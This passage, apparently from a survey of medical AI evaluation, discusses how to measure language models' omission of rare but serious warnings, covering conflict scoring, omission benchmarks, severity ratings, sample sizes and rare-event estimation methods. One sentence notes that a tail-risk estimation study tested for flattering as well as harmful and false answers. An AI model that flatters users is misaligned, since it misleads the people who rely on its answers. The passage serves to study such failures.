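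CS-C is more useful for rare evidence because CS-R shrinks as the majority grows. But both scores treat all documents as equally reliable and all conflicts as equally serious. They also don't detect omissions. The answer "the drug treats bladder infections" scores a perfect 0 if no document disputes it, even though it leaves out the dangerous side effect. ConflictScore measures overconfidence, so a test of tail sensitivity would need to measure omissions separately.

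The labelling seems fairly accurate. On a set of 2,293 claims, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts and reported a conflict for only 2% of the claims without one. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the reference labels.

In the same study, three models wrote short reports on 100 disputed topics. About 51% of the claims by GPT-5.4 Mini conflicted with at least one of the documents, and an instruction to be cautious and acknowledge disagreement lowered this only to 50%. For Qwen3-32B, a more detailed instruction raised the figure from 54% to 56%. The scoring method may be partly responsible. If a report says that one source found a drug safe and another did not, the method may split this into two conflicting claims, even though the report as a whole is balanced.

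### Noticing what is missing

An omission leaves nothing in the answer for a grader to point to. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. In one comparison, three models each scored nearly 99.5% at finding lines inserted into poems, but only 30% to 74% at finding removed lines. The score penalizes false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise a model could get full marks by copying out the whole text.

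In *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss unmarked gaps because attention, the mechanism that links each word to other words in the text, has nothing there to link to. These results are old, though. The highest scores on the project's website are still those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models may do much better.

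Finding an omission is harder without the original text. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a wrong item to lists of acceptable answers or removed a correct one, then asked models to review the lists. The models detected the additions six to seven times as often as the omissions. After subtracting false alarms on correct lists, the detection rates were 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, so the gap may be closer to threefold.

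Models also leave items out when they write such lists themselves. Reasoning before answering almost eliminated this problem for GPT-5.1 when a simple rule defined the list, but no simple rule defines a drug's dangers. Official labels and specialists are safer sources for a test's list of warnings, because a model writing the list could leave out the rare ones, and the test would then never penalize another model for omitting them.

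Models can sometimes detect that evidence is missing without identifying what it is. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) removed evidence from medical cases. When prompted to consider whether the evidence was sufficient, models asked for more information in 63.8% of cases, up from 10.6% without the prompt. But they identified the removed evidence in only 19.4% of cases, up from 8.3%.

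Making a good test case is also difficult. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, but only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The others often failed because the note still contained the fact somewhere else. Of the judges that read the whole note, the best preferred the complete note 69% of the time when the flawed note had no trace of the fact. When the flawed note restated the fact elsewhere, that fell to 53%, hardly better than guessing.

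### Who sets the losses

The choice of L depends on both medical judgement and values. A specialist can estimate how often a drug reaction leads to intensive care, but patients may differ in how much inconvenience they would accept to avoid it.

Wu and colleagues rate an error as severe only if all three physicians agree, and otherwise lower the rating by one level. This rule stops one unusually cautious physician from inflating the results. But if only one of the three knows about an obscure danger, the rule could give too little weight to the kind of evidence that tail sensitivity concerns. Letting the physicians discuss such disagreements, or consult the drug label, would probably work better.

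Language models are cheaper raters, but they need detailed instructions. Fox and colleagues measured how well two models agreed on the severity of missing facts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 without a written guide and 0.66 with one, although the second comparison also used different models and different facts. When two clinicians applied the guide to separate findings, 25 of their 32 grades matched the existing grades and the other seven were one level away.

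Models also disagree about simpler questions. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models judge whether answers recommended home care, a medical visit or specialist resources. The average kappa was 0.118, and they advise using several graders. A single judge can also give inconsistent labels. In *IatroBench*, 98 of the 329 answers tagged as complete had at least one critical action marked as missed.

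People's general preferences between answers are a poor substitute for severity ratings. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined about 5,000 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better answer and rated the safety of both. On harmlessness, the preferred answer was no better than the other in 46.0% of comparisons, though it was worse in only 4.0%. Many of the ties were presumably between two safe answers. Even so, a vote for one answer often doesn't show which omission would do more harm.

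Whoever sets the losses should do so before seeing any answers. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends doing this with a list for each case that separates mandatory warnings from useful extras. Publishing p, L and the reading cost for every fact would let others recalculate the score with their own values. If making L ten times larger or smaller changes which model scores best, the test has not established which model is best.

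### How many cases each group needs

If a model has a 60% chance of including each warning, the 95% interval for the measured rate is about 30 percentage points either way with ten warnings and about 10 points with 100. A test needs about 80 warnings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between inclusion rates of 80% for common severe warnings and 60% for rare ones. If the true rates are 70% and 60%, it needs about 350 in each group. The eight settlements in *GAVEL* are far too few for such a comparison.

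Rewording the same question many times is not a good substitute for more facts. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each case and report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results for the same case. For n versions with a correlation of ρ, the number of independent cases they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten versions are therefore worth only 1.2 to 1.8 independent cases. Rewording is still useful for checking whether a result depends on the phrasing.

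Dividing the facts into too many groups leaves some groups almost empty. Fox and colleagues sorted 293 omissions by severity and by how much of the fact remained, with three levels for each. Of these omissions, 85 were complete removals of critical facts, but only two involved minor facts restated elsewhere, and the researchers report no separate rate for those two. A first test of tail sensitivity could use two levels of frequency and two of severity, which would need about 320 warnings at 80 per group.

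### Failures too rare to sample

Ordinary sampling is enough when a model omits a warning 40% of the time, but it requires many more answers when omissions are rare. If the omission rate is 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 100,000 answers to see ten omissions, and the estimate would still typically be off by about a third. Such a low rate could matter for a widely used system, since a million conversations with affected patients would include about 100 omissions.

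In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They alter a model's internal activity so that it produces the unwanted output more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the altered model omits the warning in 1 in 5 answers and the original in 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would include about 100 omissions, each with an average weight of 1/2,000. Adding these weights and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000.

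In tests on small open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The tests covered harmful, false and flattering answers, but not omissions. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and internal activity, so outsiders could not use it on most commercial models.

A model may also omit a warning only for a few unusual questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test a small set of questions to estimate the highest failure probability in a much larger set. They convert each tested question's failure probability, P, to −log(−log P). Among the worst questions, this value tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to the larger set.

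Suppose the worst 1 in 100 questions has a failure probability of 1%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has 5%. The line then predicts about 28% for the worst 1 in 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk of dangerous answers across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. If no test question comes from a patient who describes myasthenia gravis without naming it, the forecast cannot account for such patients.

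*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The method divides a rare event into stages, so that six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give a probability of 1 in a million. Parulekar and Liu have tested it only on models with one to four layers, tiny by current standards. They also let the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it, which can change which estimation method is best.

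For missing warnings, grading errors may be a bigger obstacle than the number of samples. If 1 in 10,000 answers omits the warning, even a grader with the 2.7% false-alarm rate of Fox and colleagues' more cautious checklist method would produce about 270 false alarms for every real omission. For one specific warning, searching the answers for the name of the disease and reading those that lack it would probably be more reliable.
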